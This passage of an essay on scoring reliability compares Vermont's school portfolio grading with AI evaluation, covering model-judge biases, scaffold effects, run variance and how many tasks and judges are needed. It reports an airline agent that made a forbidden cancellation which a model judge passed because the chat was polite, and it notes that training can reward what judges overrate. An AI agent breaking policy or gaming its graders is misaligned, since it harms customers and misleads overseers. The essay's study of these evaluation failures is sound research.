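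A third researcher settled the disputes, and the team clarified the rules. The two reviewers then graded the same 24 submissions again and agreed on everything. This shows that they had come to understand the rules the same way, but they already knew how the disputed cases had turned out, so new submissions would have been a fairer test. The agent's 70.6% and the reviewers' 54.2% aren't comparable, so they don't show that the agent outperformed the people. The agent and the reviewers graded different submissions, and the agent's figure measures agreement with a settled answer, while the reviewers' figure measures agreement between two independent opinions.

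### Known biases of model judges

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) lists three biases that earlier research had documented in model judges. Judges with position bias favor an answer because of where it appears, such as first in a pair. Those with verbosity bias favor longer answers, and those with self-preference favor their own writing.

Position bias is the easiest to deal with. An evaluator can run each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and count it as a tie if the two verdicts differ. Reversing the order doesn't reduce verbosity bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position. To address that, the evaluator has to limit the length of the answers or check whether the judge favors longer answers more than people do.

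*LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* describes one way of measuring self-preference. A model rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. The researchers used the probability the model gave to each possible rating, P(1) to P(5), to calculate an average:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

They then divided the score a model gave another source's summary by the sum of that score and the score it gave its own. If GPT-4 gave 2.0 to a summary by Claude 2 and 3.0 to its own, the result was 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 0.4. A result below 0.5 means the model rated its own summary higher.

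Rating one's own work higher isn't a bias if the work really is better, so a study of self-preference needs an independent judgment of quality. In the Epoch AI study, the staff provided this by judging the human work to be better. GPT-4 and Claude 2 are very old models now, but Hong's result suggests that newer ones have the same weakness.

It may also affect GDPval's automated grader. According to *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, an unsigned set of notes on GDPval, the grader is based on GPT-5 and agrees less with experts when it assesses capable OpenAI models. Experts also agree less with each other about stronger models, according to the notes, because the work is harder to tell from a professional's. Some of the drop in the grader's agreement with experts could come from these harder comparisons.

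Persuasive wording can mislead judges when they rely on an agent's own account of what it did. An agent that confidently reports success, or keeps a customer happy, can make a bad result look good.

### A consistent judge that misses the failure

Im studied this kind of failure on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from airline and retail customers. The agent is supposed to follow the company's policy and can change the company's records. The benchmark's own method, native scoring, checks the final records against an answer key. A company serving real customers has no answer key, so it may have a model judge read the transcript instead. Im ran 2,160 conversations to find out whether the two methods give the same results.

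When the judge graded a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with native scoring only 56.2% of the time. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel, and the agent canceled it anyway. Native scoring failed the agent because the records were wrong, but the conversation had ended politely and the judge passed the agent.

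Two people independently labeled 120 of the conversations. They recorded whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the records or leave them alone. They confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had made a forbidden change.

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Model judge, with or without the policy or the full transcript | 10 to 11 |
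| Judge using the strongest model | 6 |
| Judge using the strongest model, with the policy | 0, but it failed most of the correct conversations |
| Simple rule: was a change expected, and did one happen? | 0 |

The simple rule had an advantage because it used the answer key to determine whether the task called for a change. It doesn't check whether the agent made the right change, so it would pass an agent that canceled the wrong booking. Still, a company could run a check like this on requests that its policy clearly forbids, and it would catch failures that a judge reading the transcript might miss.

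Eleven cases are too few for precise estimates. The strongest model's 6 misses are compatible with a true miss rate from about 23% to 83%. The 56.2% also doesn't measure the judge's accuracy, because native scoring is sometimes wrong too. Im cites another 2026 study of the airline tasks, in which 8% to 17% of the agents' changes to records broke the policy even though the final records matched the answer key.

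As with Vermont's writing raters, a model judge's consistency can hide a repeated error, such as mistaking politeness for success. A developer can make the judge almost perfectly consistent by having it always choose the most likely next word, but this wouldn't correct its wrong verdicts.

Other research that Im reviews has similar findings. In large-scale tests, judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts more than 95% of the time but were systematically biased. Different judges of code quality agreed only moderately, with a coefficient between 0.457 and 0.565 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the attitude expressed in their instructions had a large effect. When an agent's final answer was correct, judges found only 45% of the faults in the steps leading up to it, apparently because the right answer hid bad work, much as a good first impression did in Vermont.

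### Why more judges may not help

Several judges are better than one if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time.

But suppose all three judges tend to trust a polite conversation, and each has a 90% chance of passing a forbidden change, close to the rate for Im's main judge. A majority will pass it 97% of the time, so voting makes the wrong verdict more likely when each judge is likely to be wrong.

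Averaging scores has a similar limit:

error variance of the average = shared error variance + (separate error variance ÷ number of judges)

If the error that judges share has a variance of 4 and each judge's separate error has a variance of 12, one judge's score has an error variance of 16 and the average of four judges' scores has an error variance of 7. The average of a thousand judges' scores would still have an error variance slightly above 4, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error.

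Using judges from several companies removes some shared errors, such as a model's tendency to overrate its own writing. Many may remain, because developers train their models in similar ways and on much of the same public text. An evaluator can check for shared errors by giving the judges work with known faults and counting how often they miss the same ones. These errors matter even more when developers train models to score well with such judges, since the training can reward whatever the judges overrate.

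### What to report about graders

A useful report of grader agreement states who the graders were, how many scored each piece independently, whether they knew an AI had made it, and how much they agreed before any discussion. Wu and colleagues published both the initial 54.2% agreement and the full agreement reached later. A reader who saw only the later figure would have thought the draft rubric was far clearer than it was.

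The report should also give the rate of exact agreement and how often graders used each score, so readers can work out how much agreement to expect by chance. If a model is the judge, the report should include the model's version, its instructions and rubric, and what it could see or run. It should show the judge's agreement with people next to those people's agreement with each other on the same work, and give the judge's agreement with itself as a separate figure. Breaking the results down by the developer and strength of the models under test would help reveal self-preference and show whether the judge still works when differences in quality are small.

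Finally, the report should separate failures the judge missed from good work it rejected. A judge that passed all 120 of Im's labeled conversations would be right about forbidden changes in 109 of them, or 91%, but would miss all 11 violations. The strongest model with the policy caught all 11, but it also rejected most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly, and a company relying on it would have had to recheck them.

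## How many tasks and raters a dependable score needs

A dependable score changes little with different raters or different pieces of work. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 and RAND later used in Vermont, accounts for both at once. It splits the variance in a set of scores (how widely they spread) into parts that come from the students, the raters, the pieces of work and combinations of these. Researchers can then calculate how reliable a score would be with more raters or more pieces before adding any.

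When the same r raters grade all p pieces in a portfolio, the formula is:

reliability = S ÷ (S + R/r + SR/r + SP/p + E/(r × p))

The letters stand for shares of the variance in the score that one rater gives one piece:

- S: lasting differences between students, which the test is meant to measure
- R: differences in strictness between raters
- SR: raters' disagreements about which students are better
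- SP: differences in quality between one student's pieces
- E: everything else, such as a rater misjudging a particular piece

Averaging reduces the errors. A second rater halves R and SR, and doubling the number of pieces halves SP. Extra raters don't reduce SP, because they only make the scores for the pieces already in the portfolio more accurate.

### Vermont's mathematics portfolios

For a typical scoring criterion in fourth-grade mathematics in 1993, Koretz and colleagues estimated that S was 15% of the variance, R 2%, SR 5%, SP 31% and E 47%. With one rater and seven pieces, this gives:

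15 ÷ (15 + 2 + 5 + 31/7 + 47/7) ≈ 0.45

If a student put together a second portfolio of seven pieces and a different rater graded it, the two scores would correlate at about 0.45. The same formula gives the reliability for other numbers of pieces and raters.

| Pieces | One rater | Two raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 14 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
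| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Koretz and colleagues put the usual standard for reporting an individual student's result at a reliability of 0.90. Doubling the number of pieces raises reliability only from 0.45 to 0.54. With seven pieces, even unlimited raters would raise it only to 0.77, because the student might have done better or worse on seven others. A single rater reading unlimited pieces would raise it only to 0.68, because that rater's strictness and tastes would affect every score. Reaching 0.90 would take at least 19 pieces even with unlimited raters, and at least five raters even with unlimited pieces.

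These projections are probably optimistic because they depend on extra pieces resembling the first seven. Students had chosen those seven as their best work, and the quality of the rest may have varied more.

The formula in Koretz and colleagues' report leaves out R, although they explain why it belongs there and include it in their table of results. Researchers often drop R because a strict rater who grades everyone lowers all the scores equally, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In Vermont, different raters graded different students, so a strict rater lowered only some students' scores. Without R, the result in the example above would be 0.48.

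### Uneven students and uneven tasks

The variance in scores between pieces by the same student was twice the variance between students. Pieces by the same student varied partly because students were better at some kinds of mathematics than others, and partly because some tasks were harder. Because Vermont's students did different tasks, the analysis could not separate these two effects.

The problem was much worse in mathematics than in writing. Koretz, Stecher and colleagues (1993), in *Can Portfolios Assess Student Performance and Influence Instruction?*, estimated how strongly scores for different parts of a fourth-grader's portfolio would have correlated if the raters had made no errors. The estimated correlation was 0.39 between two pieces of mathematics and 0.77 between the best piece of writing and the rest of the writing portfolio. They were not sure why, but the mathematics pieces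 may have been less alike, or the rubric may have suited some problems better than others.

The best remedy therefore depends on the subject, since mathematics needed more raters and more pieces, while writing mainly needed more raters. In fourth-grade writing in 1993, differences between students made up 30% of the variance, the two rater terms 22%, and differences between the two parts of a student's portfolio 10%. With one rater, reliability could not exceed 0.58 no matter how much of each student's writing that rater read. Unlimited raters reading only the two existing parts would raise it to 0.86.

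Total scores were more dependable because they averaged all seven mathematics criteria. For a portfolio of six pieces with one rater, Koretz and colleagues estimated the reliability of the 1993 totals at 0.63 in fourth grade and 0.71 in eighth. They estimated that reaching 0.85 would take more than 25 pieces per student and at least two raters for each piece, which would mean over three hours of grading per portfolio. Their published variance shares imply about 29 pieces for fourth-graders and about 17 for eighth-graders, so the estimate of more than 25 may be too high for the older students. Both numbers are far above the five to seven pieces students submitted.

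### Precise averages and distorted extremes

Koretz and colleagues found that 55% of students moved to a different quarter of the total-score ranking when a second rater graded the 1992 fourth-grade mathematics portfolios. The statewide average for use of mathematical language was still precise, at 1.7 out of 4 with a margin of error of 0.05.

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of students. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the average for 2,000 students would have a standard error of 0.7 ÷ √2,000, or about 0.016, and a margin of error (two standard errors) of about 0.03. Vermont's margins also had to allow for the similarity of portfolios from the same school, which makes 2,000 of them less informative than 2,000 unrelated ones. Koretz and colleagues found that imperfect scoring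 made some margins up to twice as wide, but they were still small.

As with model judges, averaging doesn't remove shared errors, such as leniency among raters across the state. It also can't make up for missing schools. In fourth-grade writing, 22 of 246 schools contributed no portfolios, and the state's largest district, Burlington, had withdrawn.

Small groups benefit much less. The median Vermont school had 24 fourth-graders. If 20% of them received a given score, the margin of error would be plus or minus 16 percentage points, even with perfect raters. Parents comparing two such schools would have learned very little from one year's results.

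Scoring large numbers of students also doesn't correct the distorted shares of students at each score level. For example, 9% of fourth-graders were scored at the lowest level for presentation, against an estimated true share of 3%. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, but they still spread the scores out.

A rough calculation shows how this happens. Raters' scores for presentation correlated at 0.45, so if 45% of the variance was real, the standard deviation of the true scores was √0.45, or 0.67, times that of the observed scores. In a bell-shaped distribution, the lowest 9% are more than 1.34 standard deviations below the average. Because the true scores are less spread out, the same cutoff is 1.34 ÷ 0.67, or 2.0, of their standard deviations below the average, and only about 2% of students fall below it. Koretz and colleagues got 3% with a more careful version of this method.

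The distortion also affected scores between the two extremes. Most students got a 3 for understanding of the task, but raters gave 17% a 2, about twice the estimated true share of 8%. The same kind of distortion can mislead anyone who counts how many AI models cross a threshold, including one for dangerous ability.

### Runs and scaffolds as sources of error

In an AI evaluation, models correspond to students and tasks to portfolio pieces. The raters may be people, model judges or automatic tests. AI evaluations also have two sources of error that Vermont did not have to consider. A model may do better or worse when it repeats the same task, and its score depends on its scaffold.

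In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems from three models in two scaffolds. A score based on one attempt per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt they used. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be luck.

An evaluation with one task can't average over problems, so it needs many more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that, on a single coding task, detecting the benefit of a model upgrade would take about 21 runs with each model, and telling similar coding agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. If Carlini's compiler project varied as much from run to run, comparing two similar agents on it would take at least 78 runs in total, at nearly $20,000 per run.

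The choice of scaffold can affect a score more than run-to-run variation does. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), three models each attempted the same 15 customer-service tasks in four scaffolds. GPT-4o completed 10 tasks in its best scaffolds and 6 in its worst. Some of that gap could be chance, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 11 tasks in one run and 13 in a repeat with identical settings. But the same scaffold came last for all three models, which is less likely to be chance.

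### What more tasks cannot fix

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied generalizability theory to 22 agent benchmarks. Most of the data came from nine of these, on which 54 models made nearly 30,000 attempts in 13 scaffolds. The paper counted each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model.

Across the nine benchmarks, rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84. The two results are compatible because a scaffold can happen to suit one model. A customer who buys that combination gets the benefit, so it should count toward the system's score, but it is a source of error for an evaluator who wants to know which model would do better in general.

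Adding tasks would barely improve how reliably a benchmark ranks models. Hardy and colleagues estimated that unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise this reliability by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

The limit arises in the same way as the 0.68 for a single Vermont rater. The standard deviations that Hardy and colleagues report for all nine benchmarks together imply a variance of 0.608 for lasting differences between models. Some models also do unusually well on a particular benchmark (0.270), in a particular scaffold (0.130) or with a particular combination of the two (0.303). With one benchmark, one scaffold and unlimited tasks, reliability is therefore:

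0.608 ÷ (0.608 + 0.270 + 0.130 + 0.303) ≈ 0.46

Adding benchmarks improved reliability more than adding tasks did. Using nine benchmarks divides the 0.270 and the 0.303 by nine, which raises the limit to 0.76. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of taking them from one, would increase reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

This is encouraging for portfolio-style evaluation, which can include very different kinds of work, but the advantage depends on every model doing the same tasks. In these data, differences in difficulty between tasks on the same benchmark accounted for about 33% of the variance in results, while lasting differences between models accounted for about 3%. If all models attempt the same tasks, difficulty cancels out of the comparison because it affects every model's average equally. If each model had its own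 random selection of ten tasks, differences in difficulty would contribute 33 ÷ 10, or 3.3%, to the variance of the averages, about as much as the lasting differences between models.

The figures for individual benchmarks are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.15 between the model rankings that two scaffolds would produce, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58.

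### How many judges

Model judges impose a similar limit. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), nine judges scored 42 systems' answers to open-ended questions. The systems were 14 models, each run with three different sets of instructions. For questions from MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark, a single judge's scores could not exceed a reliability of 0.60, however many questions the systems answered. Reaching 0.80 with 30 questions would have taken 25 judges.

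That number depended heavily on which judges Anand counted. The nine included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate. Without those three, a single judge's limit rose to just under 0.80, and five judges were enough to reach 0.80 with 30 questions. Anyone reporting reliability therefore has to specify the judges. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on generalizability theory, recommends treating the judges as fixed when an evaluator uses one specific set. The result then applies only to those judges, and another set might rank the systems differently.

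Asking judges the easier question of which of two answers was better, instead of having them score one answer from 0 to 5, helped more than adding judges. A single judge's limit rose to 0.99. That figure is imprecise because the analysis included only 11 systems, but even the low end of its range, 0.93, was well above the limits for scoring MT-Bench answers. The judges still showed position bias, favoring the first answer by 8.6 percentage points on average.

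Model judges are cheap enough for an evaluator to vary the number of questions, instruction wordings and repeated gradings all at once. Anand's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that all three draw on the same computing budget, so evaluators can trade one for another. The paper works out the best split for several budgets. For 120 gradings of each system on MT-Bench, it was 30 questions and four judges, with each judge grading each answer once. Repeating a grading was never the best use of the budget.

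Evaluators still need to repeat some gradings to measure how consistent a judge is, but stored replies can invalidate the repeats. The service that relayed Anand's requests to the models was reusing earlier replies, so at first 99.8% of the repeated gradings were exact copies. This would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

Using human graders would not have removed the limit. On a test of article summaries, experts disagreed about which systems were better roughly three to five times as much as model judges did, relative to the real differences between systems. But consistency did not make the model judges accurate. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, yet the judges still identified only 23% to 32% of the experts' top three systems, compared with 19% expected by chance.

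### Ranking models that are nearly equal

Reliability falls when models are close in ability, and collecting more work from each model may not restore it. If Vermont's students had differed only half as much, S would have been 3.75 instead of 15, and one rater and seven pieces would have given a reliability of 0.17. Even unlimited pieces would have raised it only to 0.35, which is below the reliability of the actual portfolios with seven pieces.

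Anand found the same effect when comparing only ten frontier models. On a set of questions chosen because systems answered them differently, the share of variance due to differences between systems fell from 16.6% to 1.9%. On MT-Bench it fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. The proportional drop was much smaller on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, where the share fell from 19.2% to 15.7%, so a good choice of questions can preserve some of the differences.

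Neighboring systems in the top ten differed by only about 0.01 points on the five-point scale, and a single judge would have put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time. Using three judges barely helped. Swapping two systems this close does little harm, but a leaderboard that ranks one above the other implies a difference that nobody has measured. Researchers often report differences this uncertain. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench that Anand collected from published papers were smaller than the smallest difference a single judge could reliably detect in the study.

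These estimates come from tasks that researchers could run hundreds or thousands of times. The shadow evaluation had only one main run and one human grader per research question. Without a second score, nobody can calculate the variance shares, because a low grade could be due to the agent, the question, an unlucky run or a harsh grader. If the graders had put one agent's paper half a point above another's, readers could not have told whether that agent was the better researcher.

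## Comparing results when tasks and conditions differ

Two raters can agree on the grades for two students' work and still not know which student is better at mathematics, because one may have had an easier problem, a chance to fix mistakes or help from a parent. To compare people or AI agents, and not just their work, an evaluator also needs to know that their tasks and conditions were similar, or how to adjust for the differences.

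### How much Vermont's classrooms differed

RAND's sample of 57 eighth-grade mathematics portfolios held about 80 different tasks by one count and 90 according to the full report on 1991–92 by Koretz and colleagues. Only two of those tasks appeared at more than one school. The 43 fourth-grade portfolios held 70 different tasks, and only two appeared in more than one class. Even within a class, no task appeared in every portfolio. Seven tasks appeared in both grades, but only four appeared in more than one class of the same grade.

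A task can lower a student's score by giving little opportunity to show a skill, or raise it by making the skill easy to show at a high level. Some scorers told the researchers that teachers were assigning work too easy for the grade, apparently so that students could more easily show the qualities in the rubric. Raters have no standard way to mark down an elegant solution to an easy problem.

Teachers also had different rules about help. In 1993, Koretz and colleagues surveyed Vermont's mathematics teachers and received 519 replies, from about half of the fourth-grade teachers and 41% of the eighth-grade teachers. The table gives some of their answers about students' best pieces, which raters scored.

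| Classroom practice | Grade 4 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents and other outsiders may not help with any piece | 71% | 39% |
| Other students may not help with any piece | 34% | 23% |
| The teacher does not help with any piece | 27% | 27% |
| Students choose their best pieces alone | 21% | 30% |
| The teacher has an equal or greater say in the choice | 24% | 12% |

About a fifth of the teachers varied the help they gave from student to student. Only about a fifth required students to acknowledge help, so raters usually couldn't tell how much of a piece was the student's own work.

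Revision policies varied just as much. Most teachers (57%) encouraged students to revise most of their best pieces, 19% required at least some revision, 19% permitted it and 5% generally did not allow it. Students typically spent 30 to 40 minutes revising a piece, but in about 17% of classrooms they did no revision, and in another 15% they spent more than a full class period on it.

These differences especially distort comparisons between schools. Raters' errors on individual portfolios tend to cancel out over a class, but a teacher's rule about revision affects every portfolio in the class, so scoring more of them doesn't remove its effect. A small school with one fourth-grade teacher could look better than its neighbor simply because that teacher required second drafts.

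Koretz and colleagues also interviewed 76 principals that year. Of these, 59% opposed using portfolios to compare schools, 37% had mixed views and only one clearly supported it. Their reasons included differences between schools that had nothing to do with teaching, such as students' backgrounds or school resources (38%), unreliable scoring (34%) and, less often, differences in classroom practice (14%). Principals were much happier with portfolios inside the school, where 57% found them useful for assessment.

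If Vermont had imposed one set of rules, scores would have been easier to compare, but lessons would have been worse for some students. Some of the variation reflected good teaching. Many teachers would argue, for example, that able students should get less help with revision so that they learn to work independently.

### The states return to common tests

Vermont announced in November 1996 that it would add standardized tests to its portfolios. The tests came from New Standards, a coalition of states and city school districts developing shared standards and assessments. *States Turn to a Mix of Tests* (Lawton, 1997) reports that the president of Vermont's teachers' union said teachers had felt "unfairly victimized by comparative rankings" because they knew how hard it was to grade consistently across schools.

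State officials denied that they were backing away from portfolios, which about 90% of Vermont's schools were using, and said they had always planned to add other kinds of assessment. This is partly true, since the original design included the Uniform Test. But Stecher writes that Vermont gradually put more emphasis on the common parts of its system, and that by 2000 portfolios were still part of it but mattered less.

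Kentucky brought back multiple-choice questions, partly because they covered more material in less time and cost less to write and score. It also suspended its popular "performance events", in which small groups of students did practical tasks such as science experiments, to check whether the tasks were equivalent from one year to the next. Results had to be comparable across years because Kentucky rewarded or penalized schools according to how their results changed. The legislature suspended the mathematics portfolios because of the workload for students. When the state redesigned its system in 1998–99, it kept the writing portfolios but did not bring back the mathematics ones.

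Comparability was therefore only one reason for the change, along with cost, workload and the wish for more than one kind of evidence. Massachusetts was planning to combine multiple-choice and open questions, and Delaware to combine open questions and practical tasks, so not every state went back to multiple choice alone. These open-ended questions and tasks can still be the same for every student.

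### Scaffolds, budgets and a changing internet

An AI agent's scaffold, also called a harness, can affect its score much as a teacher's rules affected a student's. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results in which only the scaffold changed. On SWE-bench Verified, scores varied by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. On a public leaderboard, the largest difference for a single model was nearly 48 points. Papers often present gains of two to four points as meaningful progress.

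Those are the largest gaps, however, and competent scaffolds may differ much less. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that switching scaffolds changed a model's pass rate by zero to eight points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. The number of tokens the agent used per solved task varied far more, by a factor of up to 40. With a tight token limit, an inefficient scaffold could run out before finishing, which would lower its score.

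Stronger models may also depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gives scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range covers only three scaffolds and might be wider with more. Its 4.4-point spread is still larger than the gap between the first and tenth agents on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026.

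Scaffolds would distort comparisons between models less if they raised or lowered every model's score equally. The evidence on this is mixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations in which the ranking stayed stable even though scores did not carry over from one scaffold to another. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely model rankings would match between two scaffolds, and their estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 depending on the benchmark. The range of models in each study may partly explain the difference, since a very strong model will outscore a very weak one in almost any scaffold.

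Budgets affect models unequally too. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested two models on the same 161 tasks with low, medium and high limits on reasoning, and counted a task as passed only if the model succeeded on all three tries. Between the low and high settings, GPT-5.4's score rose from 57.8% to 60.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 32.3% to 55.9%. GPT-5.4 scored higher on every setting, but its lead shrank from 25.5 points to 4.3.

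Raising a model's token limit doesn't always improve its results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model regularly hit its limit on a cybersecurity benchmark, yet improved only negligibly with a much higher one. An evaluator can't tell in advance which models would do better with a higher limit.

Open-world evaluations have all these problems and some of their own. People may help the agent, and someone has to decide which help counts. In the App Store experiment, blaming the agent for the scaffold's crash would have raised its count of avoidable interventions from one to two. The internet also changes between evaluations, so an agent may do better next year only because it finds more help online. Benchmarks that rely on the live web, such as GAIA, have the same problem.

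Results also vary between runs, so a comparison based on one or two attempts is nearly meaningless. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and concede that their method is no use for judging which of two agents is more accurate. They also warn that different groups can run seemingly identical evaluations and get results that can't be compared. They think the tradeoff is worthwhile because standardization is part of what makes benchmarks a poor guide to real work, and because they mainly want to find out what an agent can do at its best.

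That is a reasonable position for an early warning. If an agent publishes an app, app stores need to prepare, whether or not another agent would do it better. But buyers, regulators and developers often need to know which system is better, or whether this year's is better than last year's. Evaluators can make such comparisons more credible in several ways, but each restricts some of the freedom that distinguishes a portfolio from a benchmark.

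### Anchor tasks

Testing organizations often compare scores from two tests by including a few of the same questions, called anchors, in both. This is a form of linking, which means putting scores from different tests on one scale. If two groups of students do equally well on the anchors but one group scores ten points higher on the rest of its test, that test was probably easier.

Suppose two evaluators try this with one agent each:

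| | Own tasks | Anchor tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 50 |
| Agent B | 75 | 55 |

Agent A scored 10 points higher on its own tasks than on the anchor tasks, and Agent B scored 20 points higher, so Agent B's tasks look 10 points easier than Agent A's. Subtracting those 10 points from Agent B's 15-point lead leaves 5, which is its lead on the anchor tasks. With one agent on each side, the adjusted result depends only on the anchor scores, so the evaluators could have compared those alone.

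Linking is useful when many test-takers attempt each set of tasks. The anchors then show how the two sets differ in difficulty, and the remaining tasks help distinguish individuals within each group. A state has thousands of students to test, whereas an open-world evaluation may have only one or two agents.

Comparisons based on only a handful of anchors are also very imprecise. If an agent passes half of such tasks in the long run, its score on ten of them has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The difference between two such agents has a standard error of 22 points, so a 5-point lead could easily be due to chance.

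The anchors must also measure the same ability as the rest of the work. Vermont's Uniform Test gave all the schools a common measure, but it would have been a poor anchor for the mathematics portfolios. Stecher reports that in 1993, after correction for rater error, fourth-graders' mathematics portfolio scores correlated only 0.35 with the mathematics test and 0.33 with both parts of the writing test. In eighth grade, the mathematics portfolios correlated slightly more with writing usage (0.38) than with mathematics (0.31). At a correlation of 0.35, the test predicts about 12% of the variance in portfolio scores, so any adjustment based on it would have been mostly guesswork.

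The portfolios may have measured something valuable that the test missed, such as persistence with a long problem. If so, no short common test could have linked them. AI evaluators would have to use long, realistic tasks as anchors, which would cost about as much per run as the other portfolio tasks. They would also have to reuse these tasks for years, giving them time to leak into training data. A dependable set of anchors would have to be large enough that it would effectively be a benchmark.

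### Equal budgets and recorded help

Evaluators can let the tasks differ but standardize the conditions, as Kirgis and colleagues did by giving every agent in the shadow evaluation the same credits and time. Agents with equal allowances may still put in unequal effort. On the TabPFN question, one agent left most of its credits unspent and the other ran out early. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports a similar pattern among agents given a budget of 5 million tokens. Many runs hit the limit, and some agents produced substantially better work when the researchers let them continue. But in 39 of the 60 runs, the agent declared the task finished. One agent stopped with nearly all its budget left because it treated the job as having 49 items when it had millions.

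Whether poor budgeting should count against an agent depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. A company that plans to leave an agent unsupervised wants to know if it will stop too early. Someone who wants to know how well a model can reason might prefer to remove the limit. Testing at several budgets, as *Claw-Eval* did, is more useful for both purposes than choosing one limit, but it multiplies the number of runs.

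Evaluators must also choose whether to give every agent the same scaffold or let each company use its own. A shared scaffold removes one difference between agents, but it may suit one model better than another. If each company uses its own, the evaluation compares products instead of models. Vats and Golev recommend comparing combinations of model and scaffold, and reporting each combination's token use and speed alongside its pass rate. This is the right comparison for a buyer, but it doesn't show how much the model contributed to the result.

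Recording human help takes little effort and keeps the task open-ended. Vermont's raters would have known far more about the portfolios if teachers had kept such records. But evaluators can't tell from a record how much the help contributed to the result. In the attempt to train a neural network to work as a computer, guidance from a person turned Claude Code's failure into a success. No fixed deduction could turn that result into the score the agent would have earned alone. To compare agents fairly, evaluators would have to give them all the same help at the same points, or none. They then couldn't clear away unexpected obstacles, and being able to do so is one of the main reasons for running an open-world evaluation.

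### Exchanging graded work

Groups that grade separately can check each other's standards by swapping samples, which schools call moderation. Vermont used it in the first year of its writing program, when an outside panel regraded a sample of each teacher's portfolios. If the panel's grades for a class are 0.4 points lower on average than the teacher's, the state can lower that teacher's other grades by 0.4.

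This works well if the teacher's only fault is scoring too generously. It can't resolve disagreement about which essays are better, which was the harder problem to fix among Vermont's writing raters. It also can't correct for differences in the tasks or in the help students received, because the panel sees the same polished essay as the teacher and knows no more about how the student produced it.

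Two teams running AI evaluations could exchange ungraded copies of their agents' papers in the same way. This is awkward for shadow evaluations, because an outside team would know less about the question than the original authors and would need access to their unpublished research. Exchanging ordinary software or reports would be easier. The teams would have to agree on a rubric but could keep their own tasks, so this remedy preserves more openness than the others, but it also solves the smallest part of the problem.

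### Choosing between pairs

Judges often find it easier to say which of two pieces is better than to give each one a score. Anand found this with model judges, whose choices between pairs of answers ranked systems much more reliably than their scores did. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952, turns many such choices into a single scale. It gives every piece a strength and assumes that:

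chance that A beats B = A's strength ÷ (A's strength + B's strength)

Suppose judges prefer paper A to paper B in 15 of 20 comparisons, and B to paper C in 12 of 20. If C's strength is 1, B's is 1.5 (12 ÷ 8), and A's is three times B's (15 ÷ 5), or 4.5. The model then predicts that A would beat C 82% of the time (4.5 ÷ 5.5), even though no judge has compared them. The model can therefore place work graded by different people on one scale, as long as a chain of comparisons connects it.

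The prediction is only as reliable as the comparisons behind it. If B and C were equally good, 20 comparisons between them would still split 12 to 8 or wider about half the time by chance. Schools that use this method, known as comparative judgment, therefore need many comparisons. In a 2019 analysis of 49 such assessments, San Verhavert and colleagues estimated that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. For 30 research papers, 26 comparisons each would mean 390 in total, since every comparison involves two papers. GDPval's graders took over an hour per comparison, and at that pace the work would take about 400 hours of expert time. The resulting reliability figure would measure only how similarly other judges would rank these papers, not how the agents would do on other questions.

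Software can reduce the work by pairing pieces that seem close in quality, because the result of a lopsided match is easy to predict. This method, called adaptive pairing, can make the reliability figure too high. If all the pieces are equally good and the judges choose at random, some pieces will still win their first few comparisons by luck. With random pairing, later results would pull them back toward the average, but adaptive pairing matches them with other lucky winners, and winning half of those matches keeps them near the top. The estimated strengths spread out, and the usual reliability formula counts the spread as real differences. Tom Bramley of the exam organization Cambridge Assessment showed in 2015, using simulated judgments, that adaptive pairing could produce a high reliability figure even from random choices. A safer check is to have two separate groups of judges compare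 the same pieces and see whether their rankings match.

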